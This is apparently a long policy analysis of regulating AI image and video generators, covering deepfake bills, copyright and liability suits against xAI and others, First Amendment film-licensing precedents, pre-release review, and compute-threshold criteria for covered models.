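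The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced NO FAKES on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Because one senator could stop it, the block is weak evidence about whether the bill has a majority.

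### Copyright

Among existing laws, copyright reaches toolmakers most reliably. Copyright owners can sue over the films used in training, the clips a model produces, or both. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work a defendant wilfully infringed. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over its image generator in June 2025. That September, they and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax over its Hailuo video service.

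The threat of such a suit helped the studios get an agreement from ByteDance six months after Seedance 2.0 came out. Such suits have been less effective at keeping products off the market. More than a year after the studios sued MiniMax, anyone could download its H3 video model.

Copyright protects a photograph but not the face in it. A woman who took her own selfie normally owns the rights to it. If someone uploads an altered version, she can send the hosting site a copyright notice, and the site has a strong legal incentive to remove the image. But if a friend took the photograph, the friend usually owns the copyright. Even if she owns the copyright, she can normally claim the fixed damages that make a lawsuit affordable only if she registered the picture before the infringement, and hardly anyone registers holiday photos.

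### Consumer protection and product liability

The FTC can act against any business whose practices are unfair or deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Letting chatbot users make fake nude images of strangers seems to fit, and the victim need not be a customer. The company behind SpyFone sold an app for secretly monitoring another person's phone. In 2021 the agency banned the company from the surveillance business, even though the people spied on were not its customers.

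That precedent is useful against a nudify app, but less so against a general-purpose generator with mediocre filters, because the FTC would have to weigh the generator's legitimate uses. An investigation can take years. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice unless it broke a specific rule or an earlier order, so the first sanction may be an instruction to stop.

A specific rule could address fraud by placing a duty directly on companies that supply AI tools. The FTC already bans impersonation of government bodies and businesses. In February 2024 it proposed extending the ban to impersonation of individuals, and asked whether the rule should also cover companies that supply AI tools when they know, or have reason to know, that scammers use them. When the agency reopened the subject in September 2026, its notice concerned the existing rule and how advertising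 systems spread scams.

Product-liability law lets an injured person sue the manufacturer of a defective product. One common test for a defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Victims of Grok's images have fairly good evidence that such a design was available, because CapCut blocks uploads with real faces and OpenAI restricted them at Sora 2's launch. They would still have to persuade a court that software counts as a product, that xAI is responsible for what its users requested, and that the law compensates humiliation as well as physical injury. xAI may also invoke Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content, though it is disputed whether the statute covers content that a company's own model generated.

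Several people have sued xAI over images Grok made of them. In July 2026 xAI sued one of its own users, as Techdirt reported. Some users have also been arrested for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. Users deserve some of the blame, since they chose the photographs and typed the requests, but that does not explain why xAI offered an editor that would carry out those requests.

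### State enforcement

State attorneys general can move faster than the FTC. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January 2026 and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later, but by then Grok had posted most of the images in the published estimates.

Minnesota went further with a law that lets the state fine technology companies whose tools enable users to create nude images of real people, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, which follows the resulting lawsuit, describes the test as whether the tool adds a realistic "intimate part" that was not in the original picture. The state does not have to show that anyone published the result or find the user who asked for it.

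At $500,000 per violation, two hundred violations of Minnesota's law would cost a company $100 million. A company facing that penalty would have a strong reason to test its filters before offering the product in the state, even if no government examiner required it to. The law took effect on 1 August, and an appeals court temporarily blocked it on 2 October (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

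### The White House's preference for existing agencies

In March 2026 the White House published a framework of legislative recommendations to Congress. It favours leaving AI to existing agencies and having federal law override state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, objected that the framework leaves out many harms.

There is a good case for using existing agencies, because the FTC knows far more about consumer fraud than the NSA does and a new regulator would take years to build. There is also a case for a single national rule. A company is unlikely to run different filters for each state, so the strictest state could end up setting the standard for everyone.

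EPIC's objection still looks right for consumer generators. An agency can use only the powers and enforce only the duties that the law provides, and federal law places few specific duties on the companies that make these tools. If Congress overrode state law without adding such duties, it would remove Minnesota's approach without replacing it. California could continue with a case against xAI if the federal statute left general consumer-protection law alone, but might not be able to if the statute covered every state claim about an AI product.

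The pending bills are more careful to preserve state laws. The DEFIANCE Act would leave states free to pass laws that protect victims at least as well. The NO FAKES Act would override some state claims over digital replicas but spare older ones, along with state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. EPIC's point about gaps in the framework does not by itself favour review before release, because Congress could close many of those gaps by making toolmakers liable.

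### Would liability make developers careful?

The argument for relying on liability after release is standard in the economics of law, though no named party has worked it out in detail for video and image generators. A company that expects to pay for the harm its product does will spend money to prevent it. The company knows its product better than an outside examiner does. It also has to keep watching for problems after launch, because liability covers features added later.

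Under the DEFIANCE Act as the Senate passed it, victims of sexual fakes would probably have to sue the users who made them rather than the company that made the tool, so the company would save nothing by improving its filters. Suppose instead that victims could sue the company. The hypothetical video service in the previous section let through 292,000 sexual fakes of real people a year. If one in a thousand of those led to a successful claim for $150,000, the company would pay about $44 million a year. Halving its miss rate would save it $22 million, which could fund a lot of filtering.

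Critics of relying on lawsuits can point to anonymous users, foreign developers and harm that money cannot undo. Anonymity is less of an obstacle when the generator is a commercial service. X had payment records for many Grok users after it restricted the account's image tool to subscribers, and its reports led to arrests. Someone running an open-weight model at home leaves no such record. Many users are also teenagers, and a victim who wins $150,000 from a 15-year-old may never collect it. Both problems are reasons to make the toolmaker liable too, where one exists and has assets to pay damages.

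Laws that act after release are easier to enforce against some foreign developers than others. ByteDance has a large American business to protect, and it negotiated. The operators of small nudify sites may have no known address, but lawsuits have had some effect even against them. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024, and the office reported the following June that ten were offline or inaccessible in California. Operators beyond the reach of American courts would also ignore federal review, so the difficulty of reaching them is an equally strong objection to review.

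The better objection to relying on these laws is that some harm can't be undone. If a company misjudges its filters, or expects to be able to pay, the victims get money at best, probably years later, and the pictures may still be circulating. Review could stop some of those releases. Liability can prevent harm only if the company is afraid of having to pay, and xAI released Grok's image editor despite the obvious risk of lawsuits. Its lawyers may have judged the risk small, and the law at the time gave them some reason to.

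The claim that existing law makes review unnecessary holds up fairly well for copyright, where the victims are rich and can sue the toolmakers, but it is weak for intimate fakes. Instead of requiring review, Congress could give an agency the power to order a feature switched off within a day. If regulators had done that to Grok's editor at the end of 2 January, they would have prevented about 1.2 million of the 1.8 million sexualised images of women in the Times estimate, assuming the editor produced them at an even rate. The FTC can already ask a judge for an emergency order, but it would first have to build a case that the feature was probably unlawful.

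## Free speech and political control

A government that can keep a video generator off the market until it passes a test has some say over what people can make with it. Critics can reasonably call that censorship in advance. American courts have dealt with a similar practice. For about half a century, several states and many cities required an official to approve each film before a cinema could show it.

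### When films needed a licence

Ohio created a board of censors in 1913 and told it to pass only films "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". Mutual Film, a distributor, sued. In *Mutual Film v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that showing films was a business and not part of the press. The justices also thought films had a special power for evil because audiences found them so attractive. The Court decided the case mainly under Ohio's constitution, since it did not yet apply the First Amendment's protection of speech to the states.

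The Court reversed itself in *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952). New York had licensed *The Miracle*, a short film by Roberto Rossellini about a peasant woman who takes a stranger for St Joseph. After Catholic protests, the state withdrew the licence because it considered the film "sacrilegious". The Court ruled that the First Amendment protects films, even those made for profit, and that a state cannot ban one for sacrilege. It did not decide whether a state could require licences to screen out obscene films.

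*Times Film v. Chicago* (1961) concerned a question close to the one AI review raises, whether a government may demand to see a work before it is released. The distributor paid Chicago's licence fee for a film called *Don Juan* but refused to submit the film to the city. Its lawyers argued that Chicago could prosecute after a showing but could never require inspection beforehand. The Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four. In dissent, Chief Justice Earl Warren listed ways censors had used this power. Chicago's censors had banned newsreel footage of the city's police shooting at pickets and, before the Second World War, had refused licences to films critical of Nazi Germany.

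Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, then showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to Maryland's board. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but it prosecuted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the procedure was unfair. An exhibitor who was refused a licence had to start the court case himself, and in one earlier dispute winning had taken six months. The Court said that a licensing system for films needs three safeguards:

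- The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected.
- Any ban before a judge rules must be brief and last for a fixed time.
- The court must decide promptly.

In 1971 the Court applied *Freedman* to obscene imports and allowed customs officers 14 days to start a court case and 60 more to finish it. The current federal programme gives the government up to 30 days with a model, followed by an open-ended stage for trusted partners, and involves no judge. If Congress made that procedure compulsory and *Freedman* applied, the procedure would fall well short of what *Freedman* requires.

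### A film, a printing press or a dangerous product

Whether *Freedman* applies depends partly on what a video generator resembles.

The comparison with film assumes that the examiner is judging expression. That seems fair, since the examiner watches clips and decides which are unacceptable. But a Maryland censor who rejected a film suppressed a finished work that someone wanted to show. An examiner reviewing a generator before launch sees only clips that testers requested, because the public hasn't used it yet. Review can still do harm, because a generator that has to refuse a subject blocks every video about it that users could make with the generator, including good ones nobody has thought of yet.

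Free-speech groups prefer to compare generators with the printing press. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025) describes AI as a tool people use to communicate, like the press, the camera and the internet. On this view, restricting the tool restricts everyone who would have used it. England licensed printing until 1695, and the framers of the First Amendment knew that history. The Supreme Court has also protected the materials used in publishing. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a few large newspapers.

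The weak point in comparing a generator to a printing press is that a press adds nothing to the text, while a generator turns a dozen words into ten seconds of footage and supplies nearly everything the viewer sees. People also accept some content controls in creative tools. Photoshop has refused to open good scans of banknotes for more than twenty years, and hardly anyone regards that as censorship, though Adobe added the feature voluntarily.

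The third comparison is with a dangerous product such as an aircraft or a medicine, which an agency may test because of what it does. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) makes a version of this argument for AI models in general. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants strict limits on advanced AI. The paper argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write and discuss, but not a model's parameters, which are instructions that a machine follows and no human reads. Its main precedent, a 1999 appeals-court opinion about encryption software, is not binding because the court withdrew it.

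One analogy compares a model to a skyscraper, which has a functional part, such as its lift shafts, and an expressive part, its architecture. The analogy works reasonably well for a model that writes code but badly for a standalone video generator, whose whole function is to make pictures. An inspector can check a building's lifts without judging its architecture, but someone testing a video generator has little to examine except the pictures it makes.

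Scholars have not settled whether the First Amendment protects what these systems produce. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that the outputs of modern generative AI are not anyone's protected speech, partly because safety laws would otherwise face the strictest constitutional tests. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, argues that the outputs are protected. Mark and Scher take a middle position, that the output is the speech of the person using the tool. That seems the most likely outcome for video, since a director who makes a film with Gemini Omni expresses as much as one who hires actors. Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume strong protection because the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

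### What the examiners would test for

If a court did treat review as a restriction on speech, the outcome would depend heavily on what the tests examined. Under American law, a content-neutral rule, which applies regardless of subject or view, has to be substantially related to an important public interest. A content-based rule, which singles out certain subjects or views, has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and courts uphold few such rules.

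Mark and Scher classify approval of AI models as an "administrative prior restraint", which courts allow if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judges and a burden of proof on the government. A content-neutral scheme might not need those safeguards. They think tests for scheming or weapons skills could be neutral because they target conduct, though they accept that a court might disagree. If one did, they say, the government could still rely on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court did not require proof of an imminent attack when it upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful negotiation.

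Much of this reasoning does not apply to consumer generators. A test of whether a tool will show a senator taking a bribe is plainly about content, and *Holder* does little to support review aimed at fake nudes. Supporters of review have a stronger argument that some of the worst output has weak constitutional protection or none.

| What a tester asks the tool to make | Protected speech? | Difficulty for a test before release |
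|---|---|---|
| A sexual image of a real child | No | The tester may commit a crime |
| A nude image of a real adult who has not agreed | Unsettled, but several state supreme courts have upheld bans on sharing real ones | The tool cannot see whether the person agreed |
| A company director asking staff to transfer money | Not when someone uses it to defraud | The same clip could train staff to spot fraud |
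| An official announcing the wrong date for an election | Probably not, if meant to mislead voters | The category is narrow |
| A candidate saying something absurd | Usually yes | The pass mark would reflect a political judgement |

Wholly invented sexual images of children are legally harder to restrict than altered photographs. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that appeared to show minors, so prosecutors often have to prove that an invented image is obscene. Most realistic examples probably are obscene, and a test limited to those would have a strong legal basis.

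Some opponents of AI regulation accept restrictions on unprotected categories of speech. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* says states can already punish fraud, defamation and speech integral to crime, whether or not someone used AI. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, supports extending the law on child sexual abuse material to synthetic images but objects to making developers liable for what users do. Neither piece supports government testing, but both suggest that a narrow test would meet less resistance than a broad one.

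Fraud is difficult to test for because a clip becomes fraudulent only when someone uses it to deceive a victim and get something from them. A tester can usefully measure whether a product will clone a stranger's voice without permission, but this measures how the product handles consent rather than fraud.

Even a narrow test can suppress lawful speech. An agency that scored filters only on the harmful videos they missed would push companies to refuse anything doubtful, such as a medical film or a nude painting. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Supreme Court said that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way to suppress unlawful speech. A test would therefore need to limit wrongful refusals as well as missed harmful videos. OpenAI measured both for Sora 2.

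### How deepfake laws have fared in court

In July 2024 the political satirist Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign video in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor signed two laws on election deepfakes that September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

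California's AB 2839 let almost anyone who received a deceptive election video sue the person who posted it. The law exempted satire only if the maker added a disclaimer, which lawyers for the plaintiff, Kohls, said would have been too large to fit on his videos. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections and that deepfakes threatened it. The law failed because it was far too broad. It punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not flattering ones, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. It also covered videos that were merely "reasonably likely" to do harm. He suggested narrower options, including a law limited to false statements about when and where to vote, or one that only harmed candidates could use. The state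 had not shown that fact-checking and existing defamation law would fail.

The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block such videos. Mendez struck it down too, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reported on 6 August 2025. He found that the law conflicted with Section 230, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, and did not rely on the First Amendment. California appealed in September 2025 and asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to restore AB 2655. Kohls and other challengers replied in March that the law also violated the First Amendment. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled, and it is less clear whether California is still defending AB 2839.

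Minnesota has had more success defending its election law, though so far mostly on procedural grounds. The 2023 statute makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election or primary convention if the person knows it is fake and means to hurt a candidate or influence the result.

- Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the Eighth Circuit refused to block it in February because a state legislator had waited 16 months before asking.
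- In a separate case brought by X, a judge rejected the claim that Section 230 overrides the law but did not decide whether it violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.
- The same judge denied X an early victory in December 2025 because the company had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025).

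All these laws apply to what people post or what platforms carry. Minnesota's newer ban on nudification applies to the tool, so it is a better guide to how courts might treat federal review. Legislators passed it 197 to 1 in May 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused to issue an emergency order blocking the law because he saw no immediate harm, Swift reported in *US judge allows Minnesota nude deepfake ban to take effect* (2026). He left the First Amendment claim for a hearing in August. In early September he again declined to put the law on hold, so the state could enforce it while the case continued, MPR News reported. An appeals court temporarily blocked it on 2 October, according to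 a later MPR News report.

If even AB 2839, which let people sue after a video appeared, was too broad, a federal pre-release test for political deepfakes would probably fail too. Mendez's reasoning does not settle whether a test for non-consensual nudity would survive, because such a test involves no view about an election, and fact-checking does not help a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her. A final ruling for xAI in Minnesota would be a serious setback for such a test. A ruling for the state would help, but it would leave open whether the government can keep a tool off the market while testing it.

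### Congress would have to act

The President probably could not make review mandatory without Congress. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the June executive order invokes no statute, and predicts that courts would quickly block a permit system created without one.

Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion in more detail. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so approval of AI models would surely count as such a question. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they enforce.

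A president might invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used in 2023 as a basis for his order on AI. Mark and Scher think it a poor fit, since Congress wrote the law to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products from the public. Model parameters are also not scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them. The case for applying the Act to consumer video generators would be even weaker.

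Congress would also have to choose a procedure for writing the rules. Agencies normally publish a draft rule and invite comments, but they can skip this step for military and foreign affairs functions. A cyber test might qualify for that exception, but a rule about likenesses and nudity almost certainly would not. That rule would take longer to write, but the public would see a draft before it took effect. Under ordinary administrative law, the agency would have to give a reasoned explanation for failing a product.

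### What officials could ask for in return

Suppose a company has spent heavily on launching a video model that officials have not yet cleared. Someone in the administration mentions that the model makes a lot of clips mocking the president. The company could block such clips overnight and lose little revenue. Nobody outside the company and the administration would know why the filter had changed.

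The Center for American Progress, a think tank, considers it "easy to imagine" the administration secretly requiring changes to a model's content as a condition of release. It cites the administration's attempts to punish critics and its order against "woke AI". It also suggests that officials could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Both scenarios are hypothetical. No one has documented a demand for content changes in the current programme, though the programme's secrecy would make either scenario hard to detect.

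People with different politics share part of this worry. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) after the government intervened in the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He called the programme involuntary licensing in practice and complained that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has a commercial interest in the issue. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the process could give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

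The White House has itself made the free-speech argument. In a post quoted in the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, it denied that it was overseeing all new models and said that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that in December 2025 the administration also objected to state laws that make models alter truthful outputs. These statements would make it awkward for officials to expand the programme to video later, but they would not bind the next president. David Inserra of the Cato Institute makes a similar point about Colorado's AI law, warning that a conservative state could copy the approach to forbid different output.

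China, where regulators assess public AI services before release, shows where political control can lead. Mark and Scher mention DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that changed the subject when users asked about the Tiananmen Square protests. American courts would not let the government openly require anything like that, so the realistic danger in the United States is quiet government pressure.

### Would published rules prevent abuse?

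Supporters of review can answer that most of these dangers come from secrecy and unlimited discretion, which Congress could remove. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the restriction. No named party has designed such a scheme for image tools, but under one based on *Freedman*, the agency could publish a short list of what it tests for and the error rates it accepts. It would have 14 days to examine a product, after which the company could release it unless the agency persuaded a judge to block the release. The agency would then publish the results and any change it had asked the company to make.

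The automatic release is the most valuable part. If companies had to sue, many would give in, as film distributors often did when censors asked for cuts. Under the *Freedman* rule, officials have to justify blocking a release to a judge, who would probably reject the argument that a model makes too many jokes about the president.

Informal pressure is harder to stop, although the law forbids it in principle. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that could not ban books but sent distributors lists of those it considered objectionable, sometimes followed by a visit from a police officer. In 2024 the Court confirmed that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing other people's speech. But in another 2024 case, people who said the Biden administration had pushed social media companies to remove their posts lost because they could not show that officials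 had probably caused the removals. A satirist whose prompt fails would have even less evidence that officials caused the failure.

Ball's remedy would leave officials with much less leverage over AI companies because they would no longer control individual releases. According to a summary from the company SmarterX, he wants government-certified auditors to check each AI company against its own published safety framework. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. For consumer generators, however, the audits would depend on each company's own standards, and xAI could have passed with a framework that allowed the images Grok made.

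### Why hacking tests raise the problem less

A hacking test checks whether a model can break into a test network, and the result does not depend on anyone's politics. Officials can still misuse the power to delay a release, but an employee or a judge could see that a demand to block jokes had nothing to do with the test.

An examiner testing a video generator could demand that it block clips of the president announcing a war because they are dangerous, which is sometimes true. That demand might look like a routine part of the review, but a satirist might want to make such a clip. The officials in charge of the review would also work for the president, and bank regulators and aircraft inspectors rarely have such a direct interest in what they examine.

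The objection is therefore strong against testing for political deception and much weaker against testing for sexual images of children or fake nudes of real people. Those categories need tight definitions, because Ohio's "moral" and New York's "sacrilegious" were vague enough for officials to apply to whatever they disliked. Minnesota's "intimate part" test gives officials less discretion.

General-purpose models complicate the distinction because officials who hold one back for a hacking test also gain leverage over any video features it has. Congress could require officials to base release decisions only on the results of the hacking test, which the current order does not do.

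## Drawing the line by the model: compute, capability and generality

Before Congress could limit what examiners test, it would have to say which models they get to see. The laws and bills so far mostly rely on a property of the trained network, and there are three main candidates:

- A compute criterion covers every model whose training took more than a set number of operations.
- A capability criterion covers every model that scores above a set mark on a particular test.
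- A generality criterion covers every model that can do a wide enough range of different tasks.

Lawmakers can combine compute, capability and generality criteria. California's frontier law uses compute and generality, while the federal programme uses a classified test of cyber capability. All three criteria work tolerably for language models, but they fit video generators badly and image generators worse.

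### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model sees in training. A token is a short piece of text in a language model and a small block of the compressed clip in a video model. For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then runs the calculation backwards to work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for six in all.

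Most companies keep N and D secret. But Meta published enough about Movie Gen, its 2024 video model with 30 billion parameters, for outsiders to do the calculation. Its largest training clips had 256 frames of 768 by 768 pixels. Meta compressed each clip eightfold in height, width and time, then grouped the result into two-by-two patches, giving 32 × 48 × 48 = 73,728 tokens per clip.

| Training stage | Items seen | Tokens per item | Total tokens | 6ND | Attention (not in 6ND) |
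|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small images | 1.94 billion | 256 | 0.5 trillion | 0.09 × 10²⁴ | Negligible |
| Low-resolution video | 395 million | 8,192 | 3.2 trillion | 0.58 × 10²⁴ | 0.09 × 10²⁴ |
| High-resolution video | 74 million | 73,728 | 5.4 trillion | 0.98 × 10²⁴ | 1.42 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | | 9.2 trillion | 1.65 × 10²⁴ | 1.51 × 10²⁴ |

These totals assume every clip was full length. Some were shorter, so the true figures for these stages are somewhat lower. The table leaves out fine-tuning and the separate models that compress, caption and enlarge the clips.

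The last column shows the operations the formula leaves out. In an attention layer, the network compares every token with every other token, so the number of operations per token grows with the length of the sequence. In training, this adds about 12 × layers × sequence length × width operations per token, where width is the number of values that represent each token. Movie Gen has 48 layers and a width of 6,144. At full resolution, attention therefore adds about 2.6 × 10¹¹ operations per token to the 1.8 × 10¹¹ that the formula counts.

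Adding attention brings the total to about 3.2 × 10²⁴, nearly double the simple estimate. For a 30-second clip at the same resolution, attention would require about four times as much compute as the part included in the formula, unless the developer used a less compute-intensive kind of attention.

An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of a legal line. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it interprets the EU's AI Act, let developers choose their own method of estimating compute, but the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. They offer 6ND only for large language models. A footnote treats a model as large if it has far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. Movie Gen's 30 billion parameters far exceed one-twelfth of its 73,728 tokens, so a video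 developer who borrowed that test could wrongly conclude that attention was negligible. The test should instead compare one-twelfth of the tokens with the network's width. In Movie Gen the two are equal, so attention is not negligible.

### Where the legal lines fall

| Threshold | Where it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³, if the model generates language, or makes images or video from text | EU, as an indicator of a general-purpose model | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
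| 10²⁵ | EU, as a presumption of systemic risk | Risk assessment, model evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |
| 10²⁶, if the model is also a "foundation model" | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A public report on each new model, plus a safety framework if the company's revenue exceeds $500 million |

None of these lines triggers government testing before release, but a review law could use any of them. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word.

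Movie Gen's training compute is about 32 times the first threshold, a third of the second and 3% of the third. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, estimates it higher, at slightly under 10²⁵ operations, but that would not change the model's legal position.

The figures for better-known generators are guesses. In a list from mid-2025, Epoch put OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 above 10²⁵ FLOP, and it could not rule out that Kling and Seedance were too. It inferred this for Sora and the Veo models because they outperformed Movie Gen and their developers had plenty of hardware. A regulator could hardly enforce a threshold with such guesses and would need the developers' own records.

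The 10²⁶ line is probably too high to cover most tools that only make video. Meta used up to 6,144 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At half their peak speed, the rate the Commission assumes in its examples, those chips would take about 38 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and just over a year to perform 10²⁶. Larger clusters are faster, but a company would need a strong commercial reason to use that much computing power on a model that only makes video.

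It is harder to tell whether Gemini Omni crosses a compute threshold. If Google made it by continuing to train an existing Gemini model, both the EU guidelines and SB 53 would count the earlier training, and Omni could be over 10²⁶ operations. If Omni is a separate network that uses Gemini, only its own training would count, though users might not notice any difference between the two designs.

A lower compute threshold would cover more generators, but also many other models. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*, Epoch had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ by the summer of 2025, and another 126 that might be. It had found 33 above 10²⁵.

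Even the lowest compute threshold can miss image generators. Epoch cites a reported figure of less than 10²³ operations for Stable Diffusion 3. The Commission's examples include an unnamed image model with a billion parameters that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, which is almost exactly 10²³ operations and would cost about $400,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Image models need little compute because images contain few tokens. With Movie Gen's method, a still at full resolution has 2,304 tokens, a thirty-second as many as a clip, but the harm from a fake nude photograph is not reduced in the same proportion. A compute threshold would also include large models that pose little risk to anyone's likeness, such as one trained only on landscapes and cartoons.

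Compute still has advantages as a criterion. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and Rijo calls it easy to count and hard to fake. Regulators can apply it without judging any pictures, which should also help if a company challenges the law on free-speech grounds.

### Staying under a compute line

"Hard to fake" is not the same as hard to avoid. A developer could stay below the EU's lines in several ways, most of which the guidelines appear to allow:

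- It could train a large model, use it to teach a smaller one, and release only the smaller one. The guidelines do not count the larger model's training towards the smaller one's total.
- It could train the main model at low resolution and enlarge the clips with a second model. Movie Gen's low-resolution clips had a ninth as many tokens as its high-resolution ones. The guidelines treat a model that only enlarges images as too narrow to be general-purpose.
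- It could publish the synthetic data it trains on. The compute used to generate such data counts if the data is private but not if anyone can get it.
- It could benefit from the margin for error. A developer that estimated 9 × 10²⁴ for a model that really took 1.1 × 10²⁵ would still be within 30%.

SB 53's definition counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which closes one gap, but it does not mention compute used to train a larger model that then serves as a teacher.

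Compute rules also do little about people who alter someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those people take on a provider's duties only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Movie Gen, that threshold would be about 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 600,000 hours on a single H100. Training a downloaded model to make sexual images presumably takes a tiny fraction of that.

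The EU can partly correct for the limits of its compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and a video company might well try this. The developer cannot avoid the classification by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe.

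### How a cyber test would score a video generator

In a typical cyber test, the examiner gives the model a program with a hidden flaw and tools for running commands, and a script checks whether the model breaks in. A standalone video generator fails this test because it returns frames and cannot issue commands. An examiner could ask for a clip of someone typing an attack and copy the text from the screen, but a generator that still garbles the text on shop signs is unlikely to produce working code.

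The language model in front of the generator could make the result hard to interpret. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that Google's interface for Veo uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before the generator receives it. When Veo solved sudoku puzzles, they thought the answer had probably come from the language model. The same could happen with a hacking problem, so an examiner would have to decide whether to attribute the score to the generator or to the system around it.

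A multimodal model's score would depend on which outputs its developer had enabled, so the same network could fail as a video tool but pass as a coding agent. The White House order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company might therefore learn its score, but the public probably would not.

### What a test of likeness or deception would need

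A model's cyber score doesn't measure its ability to make fake nudes or forged news footage. Epoch found no standardised benchmarks of any kind for leading image and video models, so capability tests for those harms would have to be developed almost from scratch. No named party seems to have proposed a detailed capability trigger for consumer generators, but the harms suggest what two tests would have to measure.

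A likeness test would measure how well a model reproduces a particular person from a given amount of material. The examiner could recruit volunteers, give the model one photograph of each, and prompt it for clips in which the person turns, walks and speaks. Face-recognition software could score the frames, and the volunteers' friends could say whether the clips would have fooled them. The amount of material matters as much as the score, because a model that needs fifty good photographs mainly threatens celebrities, while one that needs a single snapshot threatens anyone with a photo in a school yearbook.

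In a deception test, people would watch a mixture of real and generated clips without being told to look for fakes, then say which events they believed had happened. The useful measure is how much more often they believe the real clips than the generated ones. If they believe 90% of the real clips and 82% of the generated ones, the gap is eight points. A law might cover every model with a gap below five points. With 2,000 independent judgements of each kind of clip, random error would be about two points either way, so the test couldn't reliably show which side of the threshold a model with a measured gap of four or six points was on.

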